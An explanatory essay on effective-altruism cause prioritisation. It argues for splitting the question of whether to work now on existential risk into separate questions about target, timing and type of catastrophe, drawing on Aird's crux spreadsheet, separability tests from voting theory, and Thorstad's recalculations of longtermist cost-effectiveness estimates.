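# Splitting the question of whether to prioritise existential risk into separate questions

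## Existential risk, cause prioritisation and the proposal to separate the questions

Philanthropists, foundations and people choosing a career ask "Should we work now on reducing existential risk?" when they want their money or effort to do as much good as possible. Existential risk is the risk of an event that would cause human extinction or permanently destroy most of the value the future could have had. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023) names nuclear weapons, synthetic biology and advanced artificial intelligence as the main sources of concern.

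A donor with $10 million to give away could buy malaria nets this year, pay researchers to work on pandemic prevention this year, or put the money into a fund that will pay for pandemic prevention in 2050. If she answers "no" to the question above, an adviser cannot tell whether she wants the nets or the fund. A donor who wants the nets may think existential risk is the wrong target, while one who wants the fund thinks it is the right target but that it is too early to spend. The question is therefore a merged question, meaning that it combines two or more questions to which one person could give different answers.

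Rethink Priorities' *How the Donor Compass model works*, a guide to a tool for donors, begins with a $10 million budget and a single moral outlook. That outlook gives weight to humans whenever they live, including in the far future, but none to animals, and it is neutral about risk. A donor who had settled on this outlook would still have to decide when to spend.

The same tool, the Donor Compass, also contains a merged question. It is a short quiz that turns a donor's beliefs into a suggested division of her money. A commenter on *Announcing the Rethink Priorities Cross-Cause Fund* quoted a question about how much priority "reducing existential risk from AI" should receive over other causes. Someone who thinks an AI catastrophe is likely but that money can do little to prevent it has no obvious answer. Nor does someone who puts existential risk first but worries mostly about pandemics. The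 explanation under the question covers a narrower point, that an AI catastrophe could cut short the benefits of other work. This resembles a step in the underlying model. Rethink Priorities (2026) explain that if an outlook assigns some percentage chance to a near-term AI catastrophe, the model reduces the score of every fund that does not work on AI risk by the same percentage. The quiz therefore seems to use a question about priority to find out how likely the donor thinks a catastrophe is.

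### The basic terms

Existential risk is the risk of an existential catastrophe. According to *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "existential risk" in this sense in 2002, for outcomes that would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". The second half of that definition includes outcomes short of extinction, though many people take "existential" to mean "extinction".

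Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, sorts existential catastrophes into three kinds:

- Extinction: a world without humans, for example after an engineered pandemic that kills everyone.
- Unrecoverable collapse: a world without civilisation. Greaves gives the case of a nuclear war or pandemic that reduces the survivors to subsistence, after which advanced technological civilisation never re-emerges.
- Unrecoverable dystopia: a world where civilisation survives in a terrible form, for example under a totalitarian regime that uses advanced technology to take permanent control of the whole planet.

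Whether a disaster counts as existential depends largely on whether it is permanent. The reference entry *Existential catastrophe* requires a collapse to be both global and irreversible, and classes a global collapse from which humanity recovers as only a global catastrophe. In practice, nobody can observe permanence when it matters. Greaves points out that someone judging a totalitarian takeover shortly after it happened could not know for certain that the regime would last. Our donor therefore always has to work with probabilities, including the probability that a disaster would be irreversible.

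Humanity will die out eventually, if only because of the heat death of the universe, so the catastrophe is *premature* extinction. Greaves adds that even the extinction of Homo sapiens need not be a catastrophe if successors with the same morally relevant properties, such as intelligence and sentience, took our place. The three kinds also do not cover every case neatly. One of her examples is extreme climate change that permanently and massively reduces the number of people the Earth can support at any time, without hastening extinction. Civilisation might continue and people might live well, yet most of the value could be lost.

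Cause prioritisation means deciding which problems should get additional money or work, for instance whether a donor's next grant should go to global health or to existential risk. The 2025 essay *Doing Prioritization Better* distinguishes this from ranking interventions within one cause, such as bednets against malaria vaccines, and from comparing individual interventions across causes. It estimates that ten organisations in or near effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways of doing good, together devote about 198 full-time research posts to ranking interventions within causes, about 20 to ranking causes and about 4 to comparing interventions across causes. The classification is rough. For example, it counts all five posts at the careers organisation 80,000 Hours as work within a single cause because the organisation had just decided to concentrate on AI, although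 most of its earlier prioritisation work had compared causes. Even with generous corrections, most of the effort goes to ranking interventions within a cause that has already been chosen.

Longtermism is the view that effects on the far future are a main consideration, or the main one, in deciding what to do now. A longtermist comparing two ways to store nuclear waste would give serious weight to people who might dig it up in ten thousand years. Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad (2025), in *Essays on Longtermism*, give the milder version, that positively influencing the long-term future is "a key moral priority of our ...". MacAskill, Greaves and Thornley (2021), in *The moral case for long-term thinking*, defend a stronger one, that an action's effects on the long-run future often matter more than anything else about it. Their examples of what a longtermist can do include reducing the risk of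 human extinction and, separately, investing funds for later use, so a longtermist can answer the donor's question either way.

Most of this literature compares options with uncertain results by their expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. In an invented example, a grant that is certain to save 100 lives has an expected value of 100 lives. A grant with a 1% chance of saving 20,000 lives, and otherwise no effect, has an expected value of 0.01 × 20,000 = 200 lives, so it ranks higher even though it will probably achieve nothing.

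Arguments for reducing existential risk often have this form, with much larger numbers. Bostrom's best-known calculation starts from a future of just over 10<sup>16</sup> people. Lowering the chance of losing that future by one millionth of one percentage point (10<sup>-8</sup>) then saves about 10<sup>16</sup> × 10<sup>-8</sup> = 10<sup>8</sup> lives in expectation, or a hundred million. *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* goes through the same arithmetic and calls the result "badly misleading", because the reduction it requires looks tiny but is very large. This dispute affects whether such a calculation can settle the first choice.

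Donors also choose when to use their resources. Direct work means using money or time on the goal itself, as when a donor pays a laboratory to develop better methods of detecting new pathogens. Investing means growing money, or the number of people who share the goal, for use later. The same donor might hold shares for thirty years, or spend the money now on recruiting people who will work on the problem in the 2040s. Donors can easily make this choice without noticing. Rethink Priorities' model divides a donation among eight funds, covering global health, animal welfare, nuclear weapons, AI and biosecurity. None of them exists to hold money for later decades, so anyone who follows the model's recommendation has in effect already decided against waiting.

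### Aird's spreadsheet

The proposal to split the question comes from Michael Aird, an existential risk researcher. *My personal cruxes for focusing on existential risks / longtermism* (MichaelA, 2021) presents his spreadsheet of the beliefs behind his own choice of work. He made the spreadsheet in March 2020, soon after leaving high school teaching for research. He had been wondering what he would do if he remained a longtermist but stopped believing that reducing existential risk was the top longtermist priority. He then asked what led him to focus on existential risk, on longtermism, or on anything beyond self-interest. He modelled the spreadsheet partly on *My personal cruxes for working on AI safety*, the edited transcript of a talk to a Stanford student group in January 2020.

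A crux is a claim that, if a person stopped believing it, would change what they do. Aird listed about a dozen, gave each a credence (a probability expressing how strongly he believed it) and wrote down what he might do if he stopped believing it. When he came across the spreadsheet again in 2021, he edited it lightly, adjusted some credences and added a crux about the epistemic challenge to longtermism, the worry that we cannot know enough about the far future to act on it. He posted the result on the Effective Altruism Forum on 13 April.

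The cruxes form a chain that begins with the claim that there are things one should do at all. The chain then covers moral realism (roughly, the view that there are moral truths that do not depend on anyone's opinion), longtermism, and how much priority to give to preventing suffering. It ends with the conclusion that people should in some way do or support direct work to reduce existential risks. Aird presented this as one line of argument among several, and left out other arguments for and against the conclusion, the comparative advantages of particular people, and the choice of specific risks and interventions.

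His notes on what he would do if he lost a belief are often more informative than his credences. If he stopped believing the second claim, he might go back to "video games, stand-up comedy, and music". If he stopped believing the fourth, he might put all his effort into discovering the moral truth, provided there seemed to be a real chance of finding it, and he suspected that this would look much like reducing existential risk. He thought it plausible that he would behave about the same if he lost all credence in the first four claims. If so, those four are not cruxes in the strict sense, even though they are part of the chain.

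The credences themselves are shaky, as Aird acknowledged. He gave the opening claim 1% and moral realism 0.5%. Max Daniel, a commenter, found it "pretty wild" to base a whole life's focus on a chain of claims that starts with such low credences. Two days after publication, Aird wrote in the comments that his considered credence in moral realism should perhaps be closer to 50%, partly because 56.4% of the philosophers in a 2013 survey accepted the view. This roughly hundredfold change would be reason enough not to rely on the numbers, even without the separate objections to multiplying credences along a chain.

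Another exchange in the comments bears more closely on splitting, because a commenter, MichaelStJules, treated a moral view and a practical priority as the same thing. Aird had put 75% on rejecting suffering-focused ethics, the family of views that give primary or particular importance to preventing suffering, assuming the earlier claims in the chain held. He then put 65% on rejecting a downside-focused view, which gives priority to reducing what is bad in the future over creating what is good. MichaelStJules multiplied the two to get 48.75% and concluded that Aird must be more than half downside-focused. Aird disagreed, replying that a person with a mildly suffering-focused ethic could still choose to work on extinction if extinction risks turned out to be likelier, more neglected or easier to reduce than risks of vast suffering.

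MichaelStJules also asked whether Aird's "x-risks" meant mainly extinction risks. Aird replied by copying the notes that contain the proposal from a spreadsheet cell labelled "In the coming century or so". In the first note, Aird suggests that it might make more sense to separate the questions of whether to focus on existential risks and whether to do or support direct work this century.

Aird also suggests asking separately whether to prioritise work that bears fairly directly on existential risks or work on risk factors and security factors. A risk factor is a condition that raises existential risk without being a catastrophe itself, and a security factor is a condition that lowers it. His examples of work on these factors are improving institutions and moral circle expansion (widening the range of beings whose interests people take into account). Lastly, he suggests separating extinction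 risk from other existential risks, such as unrecoverable collapse and unrecoverable dystopia, which he had been including in "x-risks".

Every one of these notes begins with "perhaps". Aird gives no argument for the splits and did not rebuild the spreadsheet around them, so they carry little authority of their own. The reason to separate the questions is that one person can clearly answer them differently. The donor who prefers a fund for 2050 is an example for the first split. For the second, someone could regard engineered pandemics as the greatest danger and still think that better international institutions would reduce it more than any laboratory could. A vaccine programme that protects humanity against extinction may also do nothing to prevent a permanent tyranny.

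The notes don't make clear what "now" means. In the post, Aird describes his conclusion as direct work "done this decade", but the cell's label refers to the coming century or so, and the note inside it refers to work done this century. The choice of period can reverse a donor's answer, since someone who plans to invest until 2050 and then spend everything on existential risk favours direct work this century but not this decade. Anyone asking a donor the question therefore has to specify the period.

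Once the period is fixed, the three splits divide the merged question into four. The first question covers Aird's original 2020 puzzle about the longtermist who gives up on existential risk. It also covers the more familiar choice between existential risk and present-day causes, meaning work that mostly benefits beings alive now or soon.

1. Is reducing existential risk the right target, compared with present-day causes and with other ways of improving the long-term future?
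2. Which existential catastrophes count most: human extinction, or unrecoverable collapse and unrecoverable dystopia?
3. Should the work address particular risks, or the risk factors and security factors that raise and lower them?
4. Should the resources go to direct work within the stated period, or to investing for later?

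## Splitting a merged question into separate choices

A donor can turn a merged question into separate ones in five steps:

1. Write the claim down as a full sentence, including the period it covers.
2. List every alternative that the claim rules out.
3. Group the alternatives by the part of the claim they deny.
4. Turn each group into a question.
5. For each question, ask what to do if the answer is no.

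The donor with $10 million might write: "The best use of this money is to spend it within ten years on reducing existential risk." She then lists what this rules out:

- malaria nets this year
- a programme this year to speed up scientific progress, which might improve the long-term future without making a catastrophe less likely
- a fund that will pay for pandemic prevention in 2050
- a fund that will pay for malaria nets in 2050

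She should include the fund for nets even if nobody has proposed one to her. Without it, she cannot tell whether waiting is a good idea in general or only for existential risk.

She groups the items on the list by whether they differ from her claim on the target (existential risk) or the timing (this decade). Buying nets this year and funding the science programme differ only on the target. The pandemic fund differs only on the timing. The fund for nets differs on both, so she puts it in both groups.

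The groups give her a question about the target ("Is existential risk a better target than the others on the list?") and a question about timing ("Should the money go out within ten years, or should it grow for later use?"). Neither question should bring in the other's subject. For example, "Should I buy malaria nets this year instead?" would merge target and timing again.

The last step is to check whether she has split the question far enough. If she answers "no" on timing, she puts the money in a fund. If she answers "no" on the target, she still has to choose between nets and the science programme, so that question contains a further choice between present-day causes and other ways of improving the long-term future. If she still doesn't know what to do after a "no", she should go back to the list. She can also split too far. If she would pay for the same disease-surveillance network whether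 she feared extinction or the collapse of civilisation more, she can decide on this grant without settling which is worse.

### Testing whether questions are separable

Splitting is most useful when the donor can answer one question without first answering the other. Two questions are separable when the answer to one doesn't change how the donor ranks the answers to the other. This idea appears in research on voting, where one ballot often contains several proposals. *It Is Easy For Multi-Issue Bundles To Advance Anti-Democratic Agendas* (2023) gives the example of a voter who wants ham on a pizza only if it already has pineapple. She has no principled way to vote on the ham until she knows whether the pizza will have pineapple.

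*Cubic Preferences and the Character Admissibility Problem* (Bjorkman, Gravelle and Hodge, 2018) gives a test for whether one question is separable from another. A person ranks the possible answers to the first question under each possible answer to the second. If the ranking never changes, the first question is separable. In one of the paper's examples, a voter supports a property tax increase only if a proposal to improve the roads also passes. Her ranking of the tax options depends on the outcome of the road proposal, so the tax question is not separable.

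Boutilier, Brafman and colleagues (2011), in *CP-nets*, a paper on representing people's preferences in software, write the same condition as a formula. Let x₁ and x₂ be any two answers to the question being tested, and y₁ and y₂ any two answers to the other one. The first question is independent of the second if

x₁y₁ ≽ x₂y₁ if and only if x₁y₂ ≽ x₂y₂,

where ≽ means "is at least as good as". Swapping y₁ for y₂ must never change which of x₁ and x₂ comes out ahead.

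The donor has to run the test in both directions, because one question can pass while the other fails. *The Voter Basis and the Admissibility of Tree Characters* (Beveridge and Calaway, 2018) describes a shopper who ranks burgers with buns first, then burgers alone, then nothing, then buns alone. The burger question is separable because she wants burgers whether or not she can get buns, but the bun question is not, because she wants buns only if she can get burgers. The paper also describes a voter whose preferences follow the same pattern. He or she wants the city to sponsor a sports team in any case, but wants a new stadium only if a team will play in it.

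It is hard to say how often real questions are separable. Beveridge and Calaway cite a proof by Hodge and TerHaar that, when preference orders are picked at random, it becomes almost certain that no question or group of questions is separable from the rest as the number of questions grows. People do not pick their preferences at random, though, and *It Is Easy For Multi-Issue Bundles To Advance Anti-Democratic Agendas* reports that voters' preferences are separable more often than not, even on related issues such as abortion access and welfare payments to families. Neither finding is about donors, so the donor has to test her own questions. With two questions of two answers each, she has only four combinations to rank. With four such questions she has 16, and to test one question she has to compare its answers under all eight combinations of answers to the other three.

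Even when both questions pass, rankings alone may not settle her choice. Suppose she prefers existential risk to health whatever the timing, and later to now whatever the target. Her best option is then existential risk work later, and her worst is health work now. If nobody runs a fund for later existential risk work, she may have to choose between existential risk work now and health work later, each of which is better on one question and worse on the other. Boutilier and colleagues make the general point that separate preferences of this kind "do not imply a stance on specific value tradeoffs". To make the trade-off, she has to say how much better each option is, which requires scores.

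### An invented example

All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the donor has a credence of 0.8 that existential risk is the right target. If it is the right target, she has a credence of 0.4 that direct work now beats waiting. Her credence in the merged claim, that she should work now on existential risk, is 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32. Her full set of beliefs looks like this:

| What she might conclude | Calculation | Credence |
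|---|---|---|
| Existential risk is the right target, and direct work now is best | 0.8 × 0.4 | 0.32 |
| Existential risk is the right target, but waiting is better | 0.8 × 0.6 | 0.48 |
| Existential risk is the wrong target | 1 − 0.8 | 0.20 |

Of the 0.68 that remains after her 32% credence, only 0.20 is doubt about the target. The other 0.48, about 70% of her doubt, is about timing. This is also the largest of her three credences, so she cannot express the view she finds most likely by answering the merged question yes or no. An adviser who hears only "32%" would probably infer that she doubts the importance of existential risk.

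A second donor could give the same answer for opposite reasons. If his credence in the target is 0.4, and his credence that direct work now beats waiting is 0.8 given that target, the product is also 0.32. Of the remaining 0.68, 0.60 counts against existential risk as the target and only 0.08 favours waiting. An adviser should discuss investment with the first donor and the choice of target with the second, but can't tell the two donors apart from the merged figure alone.

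The first donor can't decide from her credences alone, because more may be at stake if a less likely view is true. So she scores four options by how much good she expects the $10 million to do in each case. The scores already account for her uncertainty.

| | Now | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Existential risk work | 10 | 14 |
| Health work | 6 | 4 |

She can now run the separability test. With timing fixed at "now", existential risk work beats health work by 10 to 6. With timing fixed at "later", it wins by 14 to 4. Existential risk work ranks first either way, so the target question is separable and she can answer it first. The timing question isn't separable, because later beats now by 14 to 10 for existential risk work, while now beats later by 6 to 4 for health work. This is the same pattern as the burgers and buns, with existential risk work in place of the burgers and waiting in place of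 the buns. She should therefore choose the target first and then the timing for that target alone, which leads her to existential risk work later, with a score of 14.

The test's result depends on the scores. If health work later scored 8 instead of 4, waiting would be better for both targets and the timing question would pass as well. The donor could then answer the two questions in either order.

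With these scores, merging the questions also leads to a bad choice. Someone who asks only what to fund today compares 10 with 6 and picks existential risk work now. She has the right target, but she misses existential risk work later, which scores 14, because she never scored it. Leaving out the later options would have done no harm if existential risk work later had scored below 10, but she could only have found that out by scoring it.

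The other error starts from a true belief. Suppose the donor is about to fund existential risk work now when a friend persuades her, correctly on these scores, that such work should wait. If she has been thinking only in terms of the merged claim, she learns that the claim is false and treats an argument about timing as a reason to change targets. She moves her money to health work, the alternative she knows best, and gets 6. She would have got 10 by ignoring her friend, and she ends up 8 short of the best option.

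If she had asked herself in advance what she would do if the answer on timing were no, she would have written down "invest, then spend on existential risk". Her friend's argument would then have led her to the 14.

### Three ways of dividing the field

The two-question example leaves out most of what someone setting priorities has to decide. Researchers have divided the wider field in several ways, and three of these ways show how the division a person uses affects which options they notice.

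The single chain in Aird's spreadsheet makes it easy to find the claim a person doubts most, but it is poor at showing different routes to the same action. In the comments on his post, Aird, writing as MichaelA, said that this makes his position seem less justified than he believes it is. For example, a donor might reject longtermism and still fund pandemic prevention because she thinks a catastrophe could kill people alive today. In the chain, her doubt about longtermism counts against the conclusion, although she would act on it anyway. The spreadsheet also contains a "very naive calculation" of the overall credence. Aird noted beside it that it might be misleading and that perhaps he should delete it. The chain's last step also combines the choice of target with the choice of timing.

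Aird had already separated them elsewhere when he posted the spreadsheet. In July 2020 he published *Crucial questions for longtermists*, which he wrote for the research organisation Convergence Analysis and later described as, in a sense, picking up where the spreadsheet leaves off. It divides broad topics into top-level questions, and those into the narrower questions on which they depend. Seven of the topics concern the big picture, including the value of reducing existential risk, the value of improving the future in other ways, and the best timing for work and donations.

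Timing therefore has its own branch. One of its top-level questions is how effectively people today can leave the work to people in the future. This divides into how much investments will grow, how likely someone is to confiscate them, and whether the people who inherit the money would use it in ways its donors would endorse. A donor can conclude from this branch that she should wait without concluding anything about whether to target existential risk. The tree also has a branch for risks, interventions and causes that nobody has noticed yet, which is a reminder that any list of alternatives may be too short.

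Convergence Analysis assumed longtermism and mostly set moral questions aside. Its tree therefore has no branch for comparing existential risk with malaria nets, and a donor who used only the tree would leave half of the options in the invented example unscored. The tree does cover the choice between extinction and other existential catastrophes, but anyone comparing them has to gather the relevant parts from separate places. It puts the question of how bad the future would be after different catastrophes under existential risk reduction, lists totalitarianism among the specific risks, and groups the collapse of civilisation with risk factors.

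A tree also makes its branches look more independent than they are. The question of how existential risk will change over time is in the branch on reducing that risk, but it matters just as much for timing, since a donor who expects the risk to peak in the next twenty years has a reason to spend soon. Convergence Analysis left the links between questions to future work, and suggested a visual map or a formal model where readers could enter their own beliefs.

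Such a model would need reliable beliefs as inputs. In the comments, a researcher who had run internal surveys on similar questions at two institutes reported that it was very hard to decide what to ask, such as how to define different types of AI risk. Respondents interpreted even a settled definition differently, and the researcher suspected that many of them had no stable view and in effect made up a number. The same caution applies to the 0.8 and the 0.4 in the example, since splitting the question clarifies what each number refers to without making it more reliable.

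*Doing Prioritization Better* makes the third division, between ranking whole causes, ranking interventions within a cause, and comparing interventions across causes, such as malaria nets with a laboratory that studies pandemics. Vinding (2016) had already worked from causes down to interventions in *The Tree of Priorities*, which put values before both. He compared people who skip the early questions to a couple who agonise over how to set the table at their wedding while doubting whether they want to marry. He argued that a small mistake about values can lead to a very large one about what to do.

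Rethink Priorities criticise choosing a cause first and then comparing only the projects within it. Donors pay for specific projects, and the projects within one cause differ greatly in how much good they do, how likely they are to fail and how soon they have an effect. A donor who has already picked a cause can miss a good project in another cause that otherwise looks weak. In an invented example, existential risk projects score 10 on average and health projects 6, but among the projects that still need money, the best scores 7 in existential risk and 9 in health. A donor who chooses the cause with the higher average can then fund a project that scores 7 at most. *Doing Prioritization Better* offers the rule of thumb that choosing the cause first works well when causes differ a lot and the projects within each are similar, but comparing projects directly is better when individual projects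 differ more than causes do.

A commenter on the essay pointed out that the labels in this scheme depend on where someone draws the boundaries of a cause. Comparing extinction with permanent dystopia is work within a cause if existential risk counts as one cause, but it is cause prioritisation if extinction and dystopia count as separate causes. A donor who assumes she has finished choosing between causes once she has picked "existential risk" may never make that comparison.

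The scheme has no place for timing, because a donor can ask "now or later?" about a cause, a project or her whole budget. Rethink Priorities' own model doesn't cover when she spends the money either. It divides the future into six periods, from the next five years to more than 500 years away, but uses them only to record when a grant's benefits arrive and how much weight a donor gives them.

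## Existential risk or present-day causes

Researchers have measured the benefit of malaria nets many times, but nobody can observe the benefit of existential risk work. In *The case for strong longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) compare the two by asking how many lives a donor can expect to save, or make possible, with each $100. They give a life in the distant future the same weight as a life today.

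### The bed-net comparison

Greaves and MacAskill use insecticide-treated bed nets to represent present-day causes. Nets save a life for about $4,000, so $100 saves 0.025 lives. They treat this as a rough upper limit on the good money can do in the near future, although they leave out work for farm animals and any effects of nets on later centuries.

For existential risk, they multiply the reduction in the probability of extinction that $100 buys by the number of future lives that extinction would prevent. Since nobody knows how many future lives there will be, they use three estimates. The main estimate of 10<sup>24</sup> lives allows for space settlement and conscious computer programs. The low estimate is 10<sup>18</sup>. The restricted estimate of 10<sup>14</sup> gives no weight to either possibility and amounts to ten billion lives a century on Earth for a million years.

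| Expected lives per $100 | Main estimate | Low estimate | Restricted estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety and policy | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |
| Pandemic prevention | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| Detecting the remaining large asteroids | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Bed nets | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |

For AI, Greaves and MacAskill start from a chance of at least 0.1% that it causes a catastrophe this century. They then suppose that $1 billion of carefully targeted spending would prevent at least 1% of such catastrophes, which would lower existential risk by 0.1% × 1% = 0.001%, or 10<sup>-5</sup>. Spending $100, one ten-millionth as much, would lower the risk by 10<sup>-12</sup>, and 10<sup>-12</sup> × 10<sup>14</sup> = 100 lives.

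On the main estimate, even asteroid detection is millions of times more cost-effective than nets. On the restricted estimate, nets are more cost-effective than asteroid detection and slightly more so than pandemic prevention. Only AI safety work still does better than nets, by 4,000 to 1, and it has the weakest evidence. Greaves and MacAskill acknowledge that there is no hard quantitative evidence for its cost-effectiveness, and they rely on expert judgement and their own cautious guesses. They also call neglect of the problem crucial to their argument. When they wrote, they knew of only one major foundation with a key focus on AI risk, and it spent less than $30 million a year on the problem. A donor who wants to use their figure today needs a new estimate of what the next billion dollars would achieve.

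### How later risk changes the result

Each estimate of future lives also includes an assumption about later risk, the existential risk that remains in the centuries after this one. In the restricted estimate, humanity lasts 10,000 centuries. Lasting that long on average requires a risk of only about 0.01% per century.

Many people who work on existential risk think the present level is far higher. In *The precipice*, Ord put the risk for this century at one in six, including about one in ten from AI and one in thirty from engineered pandemics. If every later century were equally dangerous, humanity could expect to survive about five more centuries.

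In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad builds on a model by Ord to work out how this affects the value of reducing risk. Suppose that each century humanity survives is worth v, that the risk of catastrophe in every century is r, and that a catastrophe means extinction, so nothing of value follows it.

1. The chance of surviving i centuries is (1 − r)<sup>i</sup>. Adding up v times this chance for every century gives the expected value of the future, v(1 − r)/r.
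2. If humanity survives this century, it gets v for this century and then faces the same prospects again. Surviving is therefore worth v + v(1 − r)/r = v/r.
3. An action that cuts this century's risk by a fraction f lowers it from r to (1 − f)r, so the chance of surviving rises by fr.
4. The action is worth fr × v/r = fv.

The gain from cutting risk by a given proportion doesn't depend on the level of risk, because a higher risk gives the donor more to remove but a shorter future to protect. If the risk is 20%, a 10% cut raises the chance of survival by 2 percentage points, and surviving is worth 5v, so the gain is 0.02 × 5v = 0.1v. If the risk is 2%, the same proportional cut adds only 0.2 percentage points, but surviving is worth 50v, so the gain is again 0.1v.

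The result changes if risk falls after this century. Suppose it is 20% now and 0.01% in every later century. Surviving this century is then worth v/0.0001 = 10,000v, and the 10% cut gains 0.02 × 10,000v = 200v. The donor's same action is worth 2,000 times as much because later centuries are safer.

Other changes to the model increase the gain by less while risk stays at 20%. Thorstad calculates that the gain rises from 0.1v to 0.5v if the value of each century grows linearly, so that the tenth century is worth ten times as much as the first. If value grows with the square of time, the gain is 4.5v. Even an action that cut risk by 10% in every century forever would add only five-ninths of v.

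A gain of 0.1v is still very large. If v stands for ten billion lives, 0.1v is a billion lives, and saving that many with bed nets at $4,000 each would cost $4 trillion. The comparison therefore depends on what the reduction in risk costs. On Greaves and MacAskill's figures, spending $1 billion on AI work reduces the risk by 10<sup>-5</sup>. If risk stays at 20% forever, this reduction is worth 10<sup>-5</sup> × 5v, or 500,000 lives at $2,000 each, which is only twice as good as nets. If later risk is 0.01%, the same spending saves a billion lives at $1 each. Constant high risk therefore removes most of the advantage of existential risk work, but does not show that nets are better.

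### The time of perils

The time of perils is the hypothesis that existential risk is high now but will become very low if humanity survives this period. Thorstad takes the name from the astronomer Carl Sagan, who imagined civilisations acquiring the power to destroy themselves before they learn to control it.

The hypothesis supports very large values only if the dangerous period is short and later risk is very low. The next table gives the value of a 10% cut in this century's risk when risk is 20% per century during the dangerous period. The figures for two centuries or more are Thorstad's, and the first column follows from the same formula.

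| Later risk per century | 1 dangerous century | 2 centuries | 5 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2v | 1.6v | 0.9v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 20v | 16v | 8.3v | 2.8v | 0.1v |
| 0.01% | 200v | 160v | 82v | 26.9v | 0.1v |

Thorstad compares this to a person with a 20% chance of dying each day. If the danger lasts for a weekend and a long life follows, it makes sense to spend heavily on surviving. If it lasts for a year, the person will almost certainly die whatever they do, and would do better to enjoy the time left.

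Several arguments support an early fall in risk. For example, Sagan and Ord hoped that humanity would grow wiser, perhaps by becoming more united. Thorstad replies that several countries already contain at least 5% of the world's population, so uniting the world would multiply the number of people each of their governments protects by at most twenty. He thinks an early fall in risk would require a much stronger effect.

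Leopold Aschenbrenner makes a more detailed argument using an economic model. In his model, as people grow richer, they gain less from further consumption and have more to lose, so they spend more on safety and risk eventually falls towards zero. Thorstad counts this among the best arguments for the hypothesis, but he objects that the model treats consumption as the source of danger, when most people who think the risk is high are worried about new technology. Safety technology can also be dangerous, since a system that deflects asteroids from Earth could steer one towards it. Finally, the model assumes that societies divide their resources in the best possible way, whereas each country would prefer others to pay for global safety.

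Thorstad leaves out the argument that advanced AI could end the dangerous period, for instance by putting civilisation under the control of a single entity that can manage the remaining risks. His case against the time of perils hypothesis is therefore incomplete for anyone who expects AI to transform the world this century.

### Thorstad's three corrections

In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2023) recalculates several published estimates. His first criticism concerns cumulative risk, the chance that a catastrophe happens at any time over a long span. He thinks donors should look instead at period risk, the chance of a catastrophe within a single century.

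Bostrom calculates that reducing existential risk by 10<sup>-8</sup> saves a hundred million lives. The risk in this calculation is cumulative, since the 10<sup>16</sup> future lives are spread over ten million centuries. If each century has the same risk r, the chance of surviving them all is (1 − r)<sup>10,000,000</sup>. For that chance to reach even 10<sup>-8</sup>, r must fall to about two in a million, roughly a hundred thousand times below 20%. Nobody alive today can do much about the risk in most of those centuries.

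This criticism works only if later centuries are dangerous. If almost no risk remained after this century, lowering this century's risk by 10<sup>-8</sup> would raise the chance of securing the whole future by 10<sup>-8</sup>, as Bostrom's calculation requires. Thorstad mostly sets aside this possibility, known as the time of perils, in this paper.

His second criticism is that estimates for one risk leave out all the others. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie estimated the cost of saving a year of life through a $250 billion programme that cuts biological risk by 1%. They assumed that ten billion people would otherwise live on Earth for a million years. But if the programme prevents a pandemic and something else ends humanity two centuries later, humanity gains only those two centuries. Thorstad includes this background risk in the calculation, and then also assumes that the programme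 reduces risk only in the present century.

| Chance of a biological catastrophe per century | Original cost per life-year | With 20% total risk per century | With 20% total risk and an effect only this century |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1: 0.5% to 2% | $0.125–$5 | $50–$200 | $250–$1,000 |
| Model 2: 0.00016% to 0.008% | $31–$1,600 | $12,500–$625,000 | $60,000–$3.1 million |
| Model 3: 0.005% to 0.014% | $18–$50 | $7,100–$20,000 | $35,000–$100,000 |

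The best global health programmes save a year of life for about $100, which is less than every estimate in the last column. Thorstad also considers a total risk of 1% per century. If the effect is still limited to this century, the third model gives a cost of $1,800 to $5,000 per year of life, and reducing existential risk is more cost-effective than global health only under the first model. Greaves and MacAskill had discarded that model because its creators had pointed out important flaws in it.

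The third criticism is that estimates of future lives usually start from how many people a place could support, while demographers study how many are likely to be born. The world's fertility rate has fallen from more than five children per woman in 1965 to about 2.3. Thorstad cites a projection by Mike Geruso and Dean Spears in which it settles at 1.66. Only 20 to 30 billion more people would then ever be born, even without a catastrophe. Using 25 billion future lives instead of 10<sup>14</sup> in Greaves and MacAskill's calculation lowers the estimate for AI work from 100 lives per $100 to 0.025, the same as for bed nets.

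A fertility rate that stays the same for many centuries is a strong assumption, and Thorstad invites readers to doubt it. He therefore also tests an optimistic model by the philosopher Christian Tarsney, in which humanity spreads through space at a tenth of the speed of light. In that model, existential risk work is better than a certain benefit today as long as extinction risk is below about 1.34% per century. When Thorstad adds the assumption that settlers take a thousand years to fill each planet before moving on, the threshold falls to about 0.145%.

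### The reply from uncertainty

Thorstad's lowest figures come from assuming that risk stays at one high level forever. A commenter on the essay *Should We Prioritize Long-Term Existential Risk?* objected that this requires extreme certainty. If risk stays at 50% per century, as in one of the essay's examples, humanity's chance of lasting a million years is about 10<sup>-3000</sup>, which the commenter called "a completely absurd claim". A donor who is unsure about later risk should average over the possibilities, and most of the value then comes from scenarios where later risk is low.

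Suppose she thinks there is a 99% chance that risk stays at 20% forever and a 1% chance that it falls to 0.01% after this century. Her 10% cut is then worth 0.99 × 0.1v + 0.01 × 200v, or about 2.1v. This is 21 times the constant-risk figure, although she thinks the time of perils is almost certainly false. The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell argues more generally that a 1% chance of extremely high stakes is enough to make the stakes high in expectation. Thorstad (2025) quotes and disputes this argument in *Epistemics (Part 10)*.

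How well the reply works depends on the credence she chooses:

| Credence that later risk falls to 0.01% | Value of a 10% cut in this century's risk |
|---|---|
| 10% | 20.1v |
| 1% | 2.1v |
| 0.1% | 0.3v |
| 0.01% | 0.12v |
| 0.001% | 0.102v |

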